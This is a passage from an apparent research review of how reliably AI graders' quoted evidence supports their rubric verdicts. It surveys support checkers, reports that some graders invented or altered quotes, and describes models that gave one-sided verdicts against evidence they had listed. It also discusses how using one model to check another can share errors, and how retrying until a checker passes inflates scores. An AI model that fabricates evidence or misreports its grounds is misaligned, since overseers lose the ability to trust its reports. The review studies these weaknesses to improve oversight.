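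Some criteria can't be checked without knowledge from outside the graded text. The ambulance quote entails "gives the correct first step" only if the checker also knows what the correct first step is, even though the criterion can look like a "mentions X" criterion. Rashkin and colleagues found a similar difficulty with a source that lists the running times of three films, which supports a total for *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. The rubric's writer can put that knowledge into the criterion, as in "tells the user to call an ambulance, which is the correct first step".

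A developer can replace some whole-text criteria with narrower ones, such as "states the main recommendation in the first paragraph". If the narrower version would no longer measure what the original was meant to measure, it is more honest to exempt the criterion from the support check and leave it out of the support rate. Otherwise the rate will fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the quotes.

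### How accurate support checkers are

Even trained people don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a model. In Rashkin and colleagues' study of answering and summarising models, any two annotators gave the same attribution rating about 90% of the time. They agreed with two experts less often, 78% of the time on one task and 86% on another. Most of these disagreements were over vague wording, which the experts judged more strictly.

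Many studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

`κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

When judging the output of answering models, ALCE's entailment model agreed with human annotators 85% of the time on recall (a kappa of 0.70) and 78% of the time on precision (a kappa of 0.53). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

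The largest current benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Models wrote most of the claims. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Guessing scores 50%. In November 2026 the best single model, a decision model called nimble-v4-max, scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines three models, scored the same. They own the company that sells it, but they published its answer to every claim so that others can check the score.

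Their combined system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, accepted more supported claims (89.1%) but caught fewer unsupported ones (66.6%). If 50 of 1,000 quotes were unsound, a checker with the combined system's rates would catch about 39 of them but would also fail about 172 sound quotes. Fewer than one in five of the quotes it failed would be unsound.

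Results are much better where two models agree with confidence. Hobbs and Hinson's system first had two cheap models check each claim. In 5,911 of 29,320 cases, both were confident that the document supported the claim, and they were right in 98.7% of those. By comparison, 78% of all the claims in the benchmark are supported. The system had to consult a third model about the remaining four-fifths of the claims.

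Some of the checkers' apparent errors are mistakes in the benchmarks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong labels and ambiguous examples in datasets of this kind, so even a perfect checker wouldn't score 100%.

### What people and models disagree about

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of human and model decisions about support, using answers from 45 systems in the NIST competition. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o both rated whether each sentence's first citation gave it full, partial or no support. They gave the same rating on 56% of the 6,742 sentences that the assessors judged from scratch. Based on the totals for each rating, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33.

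The gap between GPT-4o and the human assessors also depends on whether scoring is strict or lenient. In the published figures, GPT-4o found full support for 46% of the sentences and the assessors for 41%, a gap of 5 percentage points. If partial support also counts, the figures are 82% and 65%, a gap of 17 points. GPT-4o often chose "partial" where a person saw no support. With checkers like this one, lenient scoring will make the evidence look much better than people would judge it to be.

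The human ratings weren't a reliable standard either. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed cases afresh. In the cases the assessors had judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and some seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o's typical mistakes included overlooking the last part of a sentence and equating similar terms, such as "police" and "security specialists".

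A support checker's errors matter less when its results are averaged. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 systems by their average support, GPT-4o's ranking was close to the assessors'. Upadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model, with close agreement on whole systems and much more scatter on individual topics. This suggests that a support check is better for comparing the overall quality of two graders' quotes than for deciding whether a particular quote is sound. However, Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found that checkers misjudge the accuracy of different systems by inconsistent amounts, so even a comparison of averages could favour the grader whose style of quoting suits the checker.

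### Eight graders on 1,248 decisions

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested models that score citations as part of a rubric, which is closer to grading. They wrote one long report on 25 subjects, from calculus to penguins, and put errors into about 60% of its claims. Eight AI graders then judged whether each cited web page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. With 624 pairs of a claim and a page, each grader made 1,248 decisions. To set the correct labels, six models proposed answers, and a person reviewed all of them and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

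On the support criterion, the graders' kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The differences between graders were not statistically significant, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest. When claims contained planted errors, the graders rejected about 86% of those with the subtlest changes, such as crediting the wrong person, and nearly all of those with plain reversals.

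The graders' main mistake was rejecting good citations. Depending on the grader, they rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that supported the claim. These rates are rough because only about 115 of the 624 citations supported the claim, and a report full of planted errors isn't typical. The study also tested graders on another text's citations rather than on the quotes they gave for their own verdicts.

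GPT-4o was too generous in the NIST comparison, while Leung and colleagues' graders were too strict. Their instructions may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o could choose "partial support", but Leung and colleagues allowed only pass or fail and told the graders to fail any claim with facts that were missing from the page or impossible to verify. A developer can't assume that a checker will err in the same direction under a new prompt, so they have to measure both kinds of error on a human-labeled sample.

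Newer models still fall short of people on some tasks. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check whether numbers in papers by AI research agents could be traced to the agents' own records. Of the 102 claims that the model accepted, 91 were sound. Its agreement with the human labels (kappa) was 0.64, compared with 0.96 between the two human annotators. When ordinary code also had to find a match, 51 of the 52 accepted claims were sound, but the combined check missed nearly half of the sound claims.

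The best agreement comes from *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), in which a model judged whether the laws and cases cited in Chinese legal reports exist, say what the report claims and apply to the issue. The model's average kappa against an expert was 0.82. These figures, too, come from checks on text from answering models and agents.

### Is this just one model in charge of another?

One objection to a support check is that it moves the problem instead of solving it, because anyone who distrusts the grader's judgement has reason to distrust a second language model's too. The usual reply is that the checker answers a narrower question, reads less text and can come from a different model family. The evidence is stronger for some of these advantages than for others.

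The checker probably benefits most from having a narrower question. It only has to compare one sentence with one passage, while a grader has to interpret the criterion, search the text and weigh what it finds. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that the most common mistake among graders of research reports was judging something other than what the rubric specified, such as how recent the information was or how much structure the report had. A checker that never sees the whole report has less opportunity to do this.

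The NIST competition gives some direct support for asking models narrow questions. Upadhyay and colleagues compared fully human scoring with versions that gave models different amounts of the work. For the strict score, agreement with the human scoring was highest when people had edited the list of key facts and the model only decided whether each answer contained them. It was lowest when models also chose the relevant documents and wrote the list. But a narrow question can still be poorly defined. Leung and colleagues' definition of relevance overlapped with their definition of support, and the models that proposed their labels disagreed more than twice as often about relevance as about support.

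Checkers seem to do slightly better when they read less text. One of Hobbs and Hinson's component models had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on documents shorter than 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. The short and long documents came from partly different datasets, so length may not explain the whole difference. But a checker given too little text can miss a sentence that changes the quote's meaning.

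Checking a grader with a model from a different family gives limited protection against shared errors. In Thakur and colleagues' disputed cases, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-4o far more (κ = 0.60) than the new human judge agreed with GPT-4o (κ = 0.29). Both models called about half of the cases "partial support", while the new judge called half of them "full support". If the models had agreed only because they were both right, the human judge should have agreed with them more often. Among Leung and colleagues' eight graders, the pair that agreed most, on 93.6% of decisions, came from different companies, OpenAI and Google.

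Studies that looked directly for shared errors have had mixed results. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared a decision model with a large general model on 495 claims. The two were about equally accurate but made different errors, which is desirable in a grader and its checker. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the two kinds of model made errors in the same places when grading against rubrics. Taking the middle score of three language models didn't reliably help either, and on two datasets it was 8 and 13 percentage points less accurate than using the best of the three alone. *DeepResearch RewardBench* found that some errors were specific to one model family, but the most common error, departing from the rubric, occurred at about the same rate in all the families tested.

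These results fit the idea that models share more errors on broad questions than on narrow ones, but the studies used different data and didn't test this. If the idea is right, the checker's input matters more than its developer. The checker should get the statement and the passage, without the grader's explanation or any sign that a grader has already accepted the quote. People can be influenced this way too. In Thakur and colleagues' study, assessors who could see GPT-4o's rating agreed with it 72% of the time, compared with 56% for those who couldn't, though the two groups judged different topics.

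The way graders choose quotes is another reason to expect shared errors. The claims in a benchmark like LLM-AggreFact are a mix of easy and hard cases, but a grader picks the quotes that look convincing to a language model. One model has therefore already accepted any bad quote from a grader, and a second model may be more likely to accept that quote than a typical unsupported claim. If so, the 77% catch rate from the benchmark is too high for graders' quotes.

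The problem gets worse if developers use the checker to choose the quotes, for example by making the grader retry until a quote passes. Gao and colleagues saw a mild version of this in models that answer questions. For ordinary ChatGPT answers on one dataset, the recall score was 75.3% from ALCE and 74.7% from human annotators. When the researchers generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall, the human score rose to 79.3% but the ALCE score rose to 83.9%. The selection improved the citations, but the gain in the human score was only about half the gain in the ALCE score. A developer who lets graders retry should measure the final quotes with a different checker or with human readers.

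## How often quotes are invented, altered or insufficient

The best direct count of bad quotes comes from TenetBench, the benchmark in which a grader decides whether a chatbot's answer breaches a clause of a professional code of ethics. Anichkov and colleagues checked the quotes in 1,343 of the grader's verdicts. An exact match found the quote in the answer for 62.3% of the verdicts. Most of the other quotes were in the answer in some form, but 85 (6.3% of the total) weren't there at all.

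### One grader and 1,343 quotes

TenetBench's requests are in Russian and sound like routine office work, such as a school psychologist asking for a letter to parents that summarises an assessment. The researchers gave all 675 requests to each of fourteen setups, where a setup is a model in a particular reasoning mode. Complying would breach a clause in 279 of the requests, and the other 396 were legitimate.

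The grader, built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, received the clause, some background, the request and the answer. It decided whether the answer did what the user asked, whether its content conflicted with the clause, and whether it refused or gave a warning. If the grader found a conflict, it also had to copy a passage from the answer as evidence and briefly explain how the passage broke the clause.

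The quote check covered only violations of clauses that forbid something, which probably made it easier to pass. An answer that violates such a clause contains the forbidden content, which the grader can quote. But an answer can violate a clause that requires something by leaving it out, as when a client statement gives only a total for items that the code requires the professional to list separately.

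The grader supplied a quote with every one of the 1,343 verdicts, and the search had four possible results:

- 837 quotes (62.3%) matched the answer exactly.
- 288 (21.4%) differed only in formatting, because the grader had dropped the answer's formatting marks.
- 133 (9.9%) were shortened or reordered.
- 85 (6.3%) did not occur in the answer.

An auditor could therefore report a failure rate of 37.7%, 16.2% or 6.3% for the same quotes, depending on the matching rule. Most of the failures in the highest figure are missing asterisks. The rule behind the lowest figure is too lenient because it accepts every shortened quote, even one that has lost a "not". Anichkov and colleagues don't report how many of the 133 changed the meaning of the answer. If the formatting differences are harmless, the share of quotes that misreport the answer's words is between 6.3% and 16.2%.

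Before collecting the answers, the researchers decided that at least 95% of the grader's quotes had to match text in the answer exactly. The grader fell far short of this mark. Under the most generous matching rule it reached 93.7%, 18 quotes short, while the same rule gave 95.1%, just above the mark, on the 1,120 verdicts in the released data. The researchers still list the check among the three that failed, out of eight they had declared in advance. They were right to do so, because choosing the matching rule after seeing the results can turn a fail into a pass.

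Many of the verdicts with faulty quotes were probably correct, because this grader agreed closely with human specialists about whether the answer broke the clause (κ = 0.84 on 1,200 answers to the conflicting requests). The study doesn't test whether verdicts with missing quotes were wrong more often than the others, but the released data include the quotes and human labels needed to check.

These numbers cover one mid-sized model with one prompt. If the verdicts were independent, the 6.3% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, but the real margin is wider because the fourteen setups answered the same requests. The check tested only whether the quotes existed, so some of the 1,258 quotes that passed the generous rule may not show a violation.

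### Fourteen answering models in a clinical study

*Verifiable by Construction*, a Johns Hopkins University study, tested both whether quotes existed and what support they gave. It tested models that answer questions rather than graders, but as in grading, the prompt already contained the text to quote from. The researchers had a model write 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave all fourteen models the same relevant guideline sections, so differences between the models don't come from the search for those sections.

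Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences. After every claim it had to name a guideline section and copy a short passage from it. The researchers then evaluated the answers in four steps:

1. A language model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. Code checked whether each claim had a citation.
3. Code searched the cited section for the quote, accepting exact, normalised and elided matches.
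4. Another model request decided whether the quotes that passed gave the claim full support, partial support or none, or contradicted it.

The table shows how many claims were left after each step for seven of the models. All percentages are shares of that model's claims.

| Answering model | Claims | With a citation | With a quote found in the source | With at least partial support | With full support |
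|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

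Most of the models rarely invented or altered a quote. For eleven of the fourteen, at least 94.5% of the quotes passed the check, and all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's did. The other three were small, cheap models. Their pass rates were 78.8% for GLM-4.7-Flash, 69.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 66.2% for GPT-4.1 mini. These lower rates matter because developers who grade thousands of texts have a strong reason to choose a cheap model.

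The matching rule made a large difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, as it did for the TenetBench grader. Only 44.8% of Haiku's quotes were exact matches, and nearly all the others that passed did so only after normalising. The rule hardly mattered for Claude Opus 5, because 99.5% of its quotes were exact matches. Comparing two graders by exact match alone may therefore mainly measure how each one handles formatting.

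The other 31% of Haiku's quotes failed this check. A quote failed if the model made it up, changed a few words, or took the words from a different section than the one it cited. The published figures don't separate these cases, so it's unclear how many of the quotes were invented.

### Real quotes that prove too little

Claude Opus 5 attached a real quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Almost all the rest had partial support. Across all fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one real quote. Of these, 55% had full support, 43% had partial support and 1.7% had none, including two claims that their quotes contradicted.

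Quotes were rarely unrelated to the claim they were meant to support, but they very often covered only part of the claim. The small models were again worse. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 195 claims had a real quote, and in 33 of these (17%) the quote did not support any part of the claim.

The researchers sorted the claims with partial or no support, 3,145 in total, into four types:

| Type of shortfall | What goes wrong | Claims | Share |
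|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The claim contains a detail that the quote lacks | 2,725 | 87% |
| Strength inflation | The claim makes a recommendation stronger, for example "must" instead of "should" | 293 | 9% |
| Scope inflation | The claim extends advice for one group, such as people with diabetes, to everyone | 115 | 4% |
| Causal upgrade | The claim turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

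In one unsupported addition, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quote included the dose and the purpose but not the 12th week.

Graders could make the same mistakes. An unsupported addition is like quoting evidence for only one part of a two-part criterion, which a second quote may fix. Strength inflation is more worrying. If the criterion is "tells the user to call an ambulance" and the grader marks it as met based on "you might consider calling an ambulance", a longer quote won't help, because the verdict itself is probably wrong.

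Long sentences explain part of the difference between models. More than half of Claude Opus 5's claims with a real quote had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. Quotes fully supported 59% of Opus's claims under 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 or more. GPT-5.4 did better at both lengths, with 81% and 72%, so length isn't the whole explanation. Most rubric criteria are shorter than a 35-word clinical sentence and make only one point, so graders' quotes may fully support their verdicts more often than these figures suggest. Nobody seems to have measured this.

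The missing evidence was usually in the text that the model had read. The researchers took the claims that were only partly supported because they included an unsupported addition. They showed a model each claim and the guideline sections, and asked it to copy a passage that stated the missing part. Code then confirmed that the passage appeared in those sections. For Claude Opus 5, the search succeeded for 316 of 345 claims. Counting those 316 as supported raises its share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Across the fourteen models, the search's success rate ranged from 87% to 98%.

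This suggests that most of the claims did rest on the guidelines, but the models quoted too little of them. The 85.1% is probably a little too high, because code checked only that the new passages existed, and the figure relies on the searching model's judgement that they filled the gap.

The original prompt also encouraged short quotes with the wording "a SHORT verbatim passage". When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 75.6% to 88.2%. Among claims with a real quote, full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points across all the models, while the quotes became about 27% longer. GPT-4.1 mini got worse overall because it attached real quotes to far fewer claims. This result suggests that a grader's prompt should request enough text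 to justify the verdict, even though developers often want short quotes because people can read them quickly.

### How reliable the support figures are

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made the decisions about support, so two of the researchers checked a sample of 70 claims by hand without seeing its decisions. Their agreement with the model (κ = 0.86 and 0.81) was about as high as their agreement with each other (κ = 0.85). The model did better than most of the support checkers described earlier, although the sample was small and the annotators had worked on the study.

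In the few disagreements, the model was mostly too strict. Both people accepted all 30 claims it had rated as fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated as partly supported, one person thought 4 were fully supported and the other thought 5 were. If the same share of Claude Opus 5's partial ratings should have been full, its rate of full support would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%. This estimate is rough because it applies 30 ratings from a mix of models to a single model.

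The choice of checker affected some models' results more than others'. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims with a real quote, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 73.5% fully supported, GPT-5 mini 67.6% and Grok 4.3 53.6%. All three checkers still placed Claude Opus 5 far below GPT-5.4.

The results also changed when the models answered the questions again. Claude Opus 5 had full support for 37.1% of its claims in the main results, and for 43.4% and 43.2% in two further runs. Over the three runs it averaged 41.2%, compared with 78.4% for GPT-5.4. The large gap between the two models is well established, though the exact percentages are less certain.

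### Models that mark passages in a text

A few other studies asked models to find and label passages in a text, which is close to what a grader does when it looks for evidence. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested graders directly, using models to look for errors in texts such as weather forecasts and football reports, and for propaganda techniques in news articles. For each problem, the model had to copy the passage, name the type of problem and give a reason. The researchers judged 216 of these annotations without knowing which model had produced them, and rated 49.5% as correct and 9.2% as partly correct.

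In the remaining cases, the model had usually chosen the wrong type of problem or marked a correct passage as an error, sometimes even though its own explanation confirmed that the passage matched the data.

This was in effect a manual check of whether graders' evidence supported their labels, and about half of the evidence did not fully justify the label. But the figure may not apply to rubric grading in general. The researchers sampled the same number of annotations for each type of problem within a task, so rare types counted for more than they would in normal use. The models date from early 2025 or before. The task was also hard for people. The researchers rated only 45% of 108 annotations by paid crowdworkers as correct, even though the workers had passed a qualification test.

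Other studies compare the passages that models choose with those that people choose. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) did this for translation errors, using the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most of the passages that people marked and few others. Four models scored between 0.39 and 0.44 against human annotators, while the annotators scored 0.51 against each other. *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025) used a similar score to test how well open models pick out the words that show a speaker's emotion in transcripts of real speech. The best model reached 0.67 on single sentences, but none scored above 0.41 on five-sentence passages.

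Two people can quote different sentences to justify the same verdict and both be right, so these scores are not failure rates for quotes. Kasner and colleagues found that even the model annotations they had judged correct overlapped with the human ones by only 24%, measured in characters and counting only passages with the same label.

### The rates side by side

The next table gives all the main results as failure rates. "Not found" means the quote check failed, so it includes both altered and invented quotes.

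| Source and task | Measured on | Matching rule or test | Denominator | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anichkov and colleagues, breaches of ethics codes | Grader (built on Qwen3.6-27B) | Not an exact match | 1,343 violation verdicts | 37.7% |
| Same | Same | Not found when formatting is ignored | Same | 16.2% |
| Same | Same | Not found, even shortened or reordered | Same | 6.3% |
| Kasner and colleagues, errors and propaganda | Six graders | Annotation not fully correct, according to people | 216 annotations | 50.5% |
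| *Verifiable by Construction*, clinical questions | Eleven answering models | Not found by exact, normalised or elided match | Each model's citations (673 to 1,065, depending on the model) | 0–5.5% |
| Same | Claude Haiku 4.5, answering | Same | 783 citations | 31.0% |
| Same | GPT-5.4, answering | Quotes don't give full support | 527 claims with a real quote | 23.1% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5, answering | Quotes don't give full support | 645 claims with a real quote | 62.2% |
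| Same | Fourteen answering models | Quotes give no support or contradict the claim | 7,049 claims with a real quote | 1.7% |

Many of these rates can't be compared directly. The rule behind the TenetBench grader's 6.3% accepts shortened and reordered quotes, while the clinical study accepted missing words only if the model had marked the gap with an ellipsis, so the similarity between the 6.3% and the better answering models' rates is misleading. The fairest comparison uses the grader's 16.2%, which falls between the rates for the eleven better answering models and the three small ones. Even then, the grader had to copy from chatbot replies full of formatting marks, while the answering models copied from edited guidelines that the researchers had converted to plain text.

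The denominators also differ. A claim with two quotes passes the check if one of them is real, so counting claims misses some bad quotes that counting citations would catch. The rates of insufficient support exclude claims whose quotes failed that check, so a model that invents many quotes looks better on support than it would if those claims counted as failures.

Data on graders are missing for several common uses. Hong and colleagues tested their method on two collections of student essays, but in their main results they report agreement with human scores, not the share of evidence items that passed verification. For clinical interviews, the software in *Spec 053* counts how many quotes it rejects for each patient, but the document's only example of an invented quote is hypothetical. For reviews of AI transcripts, Dubois and colleagues don't say how often graders report content that isn't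 in the transcript.

Some developers must already have data on how often graders' quotes fail verification. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of how models use web pages, a grader has to back each finding with a word-for-word quote from the page. Code checks the quote, and findings with unverified quotes go to a person. Any system that works this way produces a count of failed quotes if its developers keep the log.

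The largest gap is that no study here has measured how many of a grader's quotes justify its ordinary met and not-met verdicts, counting only quotes that appear in the text. The work on answering models suggests that insufficient quotes will be more common than invented ones, at least for strong models. The size of the difference will depend on the rubric, because a criterion with one simple requirement needs less evidence than a long clinical claim.

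Until someone measures this, developers should count failures on their own graders instead of using a rate from this table. TenetBench's four-way count is a good way to report the results, because readers can apply whichever matching rule they prefer. The results would be more useful if a person also read the shortened and reordered quotes and recorded how many had changed the meaning.

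## Quotes that mislead and verdicts with nothing to quote

The quote check and the support check both test one passage at a time, so they can miss problems elsewhere in the text, such as a later sentence that retracts the quoted one. They also have nothing to test when a grader correctly decides that the text leaves something out.

### How a real quote can mislead

A real quote can mislead in at least three ways. The writer may state a view only to reject it, as the chatbot does with "you can wait until morning". The grader may cut off a condition, for example by quoting "Call an ambulance" without "if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes". Or the writer may contradict the quote elsewhere, as the chatbot would if a longer version of its chest-pain reply ended with a new paragraph saying "Chest pain is rarely serious, though, so there is no need to call anyone tonight."

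The table shows the correct result of a support check for each kind of quote and each amount of text the checker gets. The last row uses the longer reply. All three quotes pass the quote check.

| Statement | Quote | Quote alone | Full sentence | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply advises the user to wait | "you can wait until morning" | Full support | None | None |
| The reply tells the user to call an ambulance at once | "Call an ambulance" | Full support | Partial | Partial |
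| The reply tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain persists | "Call an ambulance if the pain lasts longer than 15 minutes" | Full support | Full support | None |

In the first row, the checker should reject the quote once it can also read "Some websites say" and "but that is unsafe".

The full sentence isn't enough in the last row, because the contradiction comes a paragraph later. Giving the checker the whole text would solve this in principle, but the checker would then have to do the grader's job of searching the text and weighing what it finds. A reasonable compromise is to give the checker the paragraph or message around the quote and run a separate search for passages that contradict the statement.

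In a law exam, even a paragraph may be too little context for a quoted sentence. Nagl explains that German students write an opinion in which they raise each legal question, set out the requirements, apply them to the facts and reach a result. These opinions run to many pages, so the result that changes the meaning of a quoted sentence may be far from that sentence.

### Models that find both sides and choose one

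Finding the contradicting passage helps only if the passage affects the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, June 2026) tested whether it does in fact-checking models, which judge whether a set of evidence supports a claim. Rubric graders judge whether a text meets a criterion. The tasks are similar enough for the results to be a warning, but the error rates may differ.

Xu used 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence gathered by annotators. The models could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting". In the dataset, 150 of these claims had the label "conflicting", and Xu counted an error whenever a model answered "supports" or "refutes" for one of them. The prompt contained the evidence for both sides, so a poor search can't explain the errors.

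One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models mistakenly answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96 out of 1. A grader could make the same mistake by quoting the general rule accurately and ignoring the exception.

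The panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini gave a one-sided verdict on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%). Xu then tested four newer models individually. The table shows their rates of one-sided verdicts with the main prompt, with a neutral prompt, and after the model had listed the evidence for and against the claim.

| Model | One-sided verdicts, main prompt | Neutral prompt | After listing both sides |
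|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 25.0% |

The main prompt pushed the models towards "conflicting". It described four situations that call for this label, told the models not to turn a mixed case into "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". The neutral prompt only explained each of the four labels in a few words. Many rubric prompts don't cover mixed evidence, so the rates under the neutral prompt may be the better guide to how an ordinary grader behaves.

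Graders often don't have a label for mixed evidence. When Xu removed "conflicting" and left the other three options, the panel gave a one-sided verdict on 88.7% of the conflicting claims. The third option, "not enough evidence", resembles Autorubric's "cannot assess", and neither describes a text that contains contradictory statements. A developer who wants to find such texts should give the grader a separate label for them.

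Xu also tested whether the models had overlooked the other side. In a new conversation that left out its earlier verdict, each model had to say whether the evidence contained both support and refutation and to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides for 29 of the 44 claims where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both models rarely reported two sides where a one-sided verdict was correct (7.5% and 11.6% of those claims). The other two models did too poorly on a control test for their answers to count.

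These answers show that the two models could find the conflict when asked about it, but not that they had detected it while choosing a verdict. The listing test, which gives more direct evidence, had each model list the evidence on both sides and then give its verdict in a new conversation with its own list in the prompt. Many of the remaining one-sided verdicts went against evidence in that list: 18 of 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 23 of 33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4. The models had typically listed two opposing items. An auditor therefore can't assume that a grader has weighed both sides properly just because it has quoted both.

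All these rates depend on the dataset's "conflicting" labels, which may be unreliable. Xu planned an independent review but completed only a trial round, in which two people relabelled 20 claims. They chose the same label for 10 claims but never agreed that a claim should stay "conflicting". Some of the models' supposed errors may therefore be defensible verdicts.

Xu ran each test only once. When a different service hosted gpt-oss-120b, the model repeated its original verdict on only 78% of the claims, which suggests that the exact rates are unstable. On a second dataset, where Xu had artificially combined supporting and refuting sentences, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest error rate of the four models (24%) instead of the highest.

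### The cost of asking for evidence on both sides

A developer can require the grader to give the best passage for "met" and the best for "not met" before it decides. In Xu's study, listing both sides reduced one-sided verdicts by 8 to 11 percentage points for three of the four models and made no clear difference for Mistral Small 4. The method also took two requests per verdict instead of one.

The larger drawback is that a model may start to report conflict where there is none. On claims with one-sided evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered "conflicting" 9% of the time before it listed both sides and 20% of the time after. The rate went from about 5% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 5, an increase that could be due to chance, and stayed at 4% for gpt-oss-120b.

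Xu's sample has far more conflicting claims than most grading tasks would. Suppose 100 of 1,000 verdicts concern texts with conflicting evidence and the other 900 concern one-sided texts. At GPT-5.6 Terra's rates, listing both sides would prevent about 11 one-sided verdicts and create about 99 false reports of conflict. At gpt-oss-120b's rates, it would prevent about 9 one-sided verdicts and create no false reports. A developer therefore has to measure this trade-off on the model they plan to use.

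The lists can still help an auditor when the verdict is wrong. A reviewer who saw GPT-5.6 Terra's lists would find opposing evidence next to two-thirds of its remaining one-sided verdicts, and code could hold back any verdict with evidence on both sides. The grader must be free to answer "none found" for either side.

### Verdicts of absence

A "not met" verdict often means that nothing in the text meets the criterion, as with the medication verdict on the chest-pain reply. One good passage is enough to support a "met" verdict on "asks about medication", but no single quote can prove a "not met" verdict, because that verdict covers the whole text. A checker can still disprove it by quoting one passage that does ask about medication.

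A verdict's label doesn't always show whether the verdict claims that something is present or absent. If a rubric has a penalty for "fails to ask about medication", then "met" means the question is missing, so there is nothing to quote. Developers should therefore mark in advance which verdicts on each criterion a quote can support.

A grader can overlook a passage and wrongly report that something is missing, or it can fail to notice a gap and grade an incomplete answer as complete. Most tests of models have measured the second mistake.

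### Do models notice what is missing?

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could list what was missing from a text when given both the original and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers deleted. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 49.3%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes.

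Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines into the poems and software changes, all three models they retested scored at least 86%. Fu and colleagues suggest that deletions are harder because attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each part of a text to the others, has nothing to pick out where a line is missing. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. But a grader can't use such markers, because it would have to know where the gaps are to place them.

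These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. The project's website, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed 2025 models in the top places in June 2026, so the table is a poor guide to current systems. Letting the model write code may also make much of the task easy. Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, an online table of results, lists a May 2026 method that had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code. It scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, but only 44.7% on software changes. In any case, a grader seldom has a complete copy of the text to compare with.

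In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and deleted 10% to 70% of the steps in the middle of each. At the highest rate, a typical 13-step solution loses 6 steps. Three AI graders, which were not shown the original solutions, then scored the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which for this purpose could also see the original solution and the deleted steps.

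| Middle steps deleted | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
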